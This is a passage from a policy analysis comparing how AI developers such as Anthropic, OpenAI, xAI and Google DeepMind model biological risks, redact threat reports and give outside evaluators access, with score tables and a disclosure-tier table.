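| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% | 21% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
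| Microsoft | 0% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 18% |

Magic and Naver had the lowest risk-modelling scores, at 4% each. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for defining a risk-modelling method, and none scored above 10% for using red-team findings to update its risk models. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so outsiders could not check how it had ranked them. Signatories to the EU code must now make such estimates for the AI Office, though they need not publish them in full.

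The scores also overstate outside validation in biology. Anthropic scored 50% partly because it planned independent checks on threat modelling for the security of its models. Its framework did not mention similar checks for its main risk areas, which include biological weapons.

xAI's result shows why a good description of a threat is not enough. Its framework divided the AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons into five steps, which Stelling and colleagues considered the best published example in the industry. Yet xAI scored only 5% for how it would treat risks, the lowest of the 12.

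Google DeepMind lost points elsewhere for making its thresholds less specific. An earlier version of its framework referred to particular kinds of scientific help, but the 2025 version referred to uplift "in reference scenarios". The threshold now depends more on those scenarios, so a reader who doesn't know them can't tell what would cross it.

The grades measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a process was present, not how well it worked. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the threat models in its Risk Reports. Their study covered only frameworks, so it would have excluded those reports anyway. Anthropic's 29% is therefore a poor guide to how much it publishes now.

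Small judgements can also change the ranking. If the graders had given Anthropic 50% instead of 25% for publishing its risk models, its risk-modelling score would have risen by 10 points and passed xAI's. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge the scores.

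### Three levels of secrecy

SaferAI gives companies credit for publishing their threat models with the dangerous parts removed, but companies and biosecurity experts still have to decide which parts are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's three reporting tiers are an early attempt at an industry standard for biological evaluations.

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations |
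| 2 | Trusted networks, including agencies, researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | Those directly responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

If the possible harm is very large, the Forum recommends keeping the full threat model mostly private, even within trusted networks. The scenarios that matter most may therefore get the fewest outside checks.

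The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and those details should be safer to share. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the model's overall risk level. This may limit the danger, but it gives the public less evidence about the models that are most worrying.

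The Forum suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. It proposes no similar schedule for threat models, but a review date would help, because some details may become harmless as defences improve or the information becomes public in other ways.

### Who sees the unredacted version?

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact Risk Reports for reasons including legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. Readers of the February 2026 report therefore know that its known-weapon scenario has a redacted variant, but they can't judge how much that variant adds to the risk.

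Under the same policy, at least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted final report. External reviewers would see almost as much, since the company would withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic would ask them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning and whether its redactions were justified. They could criticise the company freely but not reveal confidential material.

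Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if at least one model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent an outside reader from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. Crossing CB-2 is not enough, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted account of a model that helps people develop novel weapons without triggering a mandatory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can request a review in any case, but the policy would be stronger if crossing CB-2 also triggered one. Anthropic's June proposal would go further than its own policy by making independent evaluation of biological risks a regular legal duty.

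Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. None of the four focuses mainly on biology, so their access doesn't by itself provide the outside biological assessment that MCNAIR found missing for Mythos 5.1.

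| Reader | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Signatories' full model reports, except where national security law requires redactions | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| US government testers | What developers agree to share | Depends on the arrangement |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | The Risk Report with only legal redactions | Criticism, without confidential details |
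| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their agreed access and scope | Their own findings, subject to limited redactions |

The EU code also requires signatories to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the necessary expertise and experience testing AI. A company that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

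### How much should developers publish?

Outsiders can find errors only in assumptions they know about. Anthropic had published its view that attackers need sustained help, so thezvi could challenge it. A list of access routes can also help people notice what is missing. Anthropic left feedback platforms out of its threat model, and any contractor on those platforms could have pointed out the omission if they had known what the list was for. Publication makes it harder for a company to change an assumption quietly when a new model is ready for release.

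However, publishing a complete threat model could show an attacker which steps stop most people, which kinds of help would matter most and where the defences are weak. A company can't withdraw this information once others have copied it. Publication could also make the documents worse, because staff may write less candidly if they expect rivals, lawyers and attackers to read them. These are good reasons to keep the technical route secret, and perhaps to hide that an especially worrying route exists.

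The reasons for hiding details that could help someone make a weapon are much weaker for the rest of the scenario. Many disputes about threat models concern the attacker's training, the time available, the baseline for uplift, the rough probability of an attempt and how much the conclusion depends on a safeguard. Developers can usually describe these without helping anyone make a weapon. Where even that would be dangerous, a reviewer with biological expertise and full access could publish a judgement on whether the hidden details support the conclusion.

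Anthropic's policy proposal includes a useful test for redactions: a reader of the public report should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Only someone who has seen both versions can apply this test, so a developer should not be the sole judge of whether its report passes. Anthropic could start by asking an outside biosecurity expert to read the variant it redacted in February and report whether it changes the overall risk.
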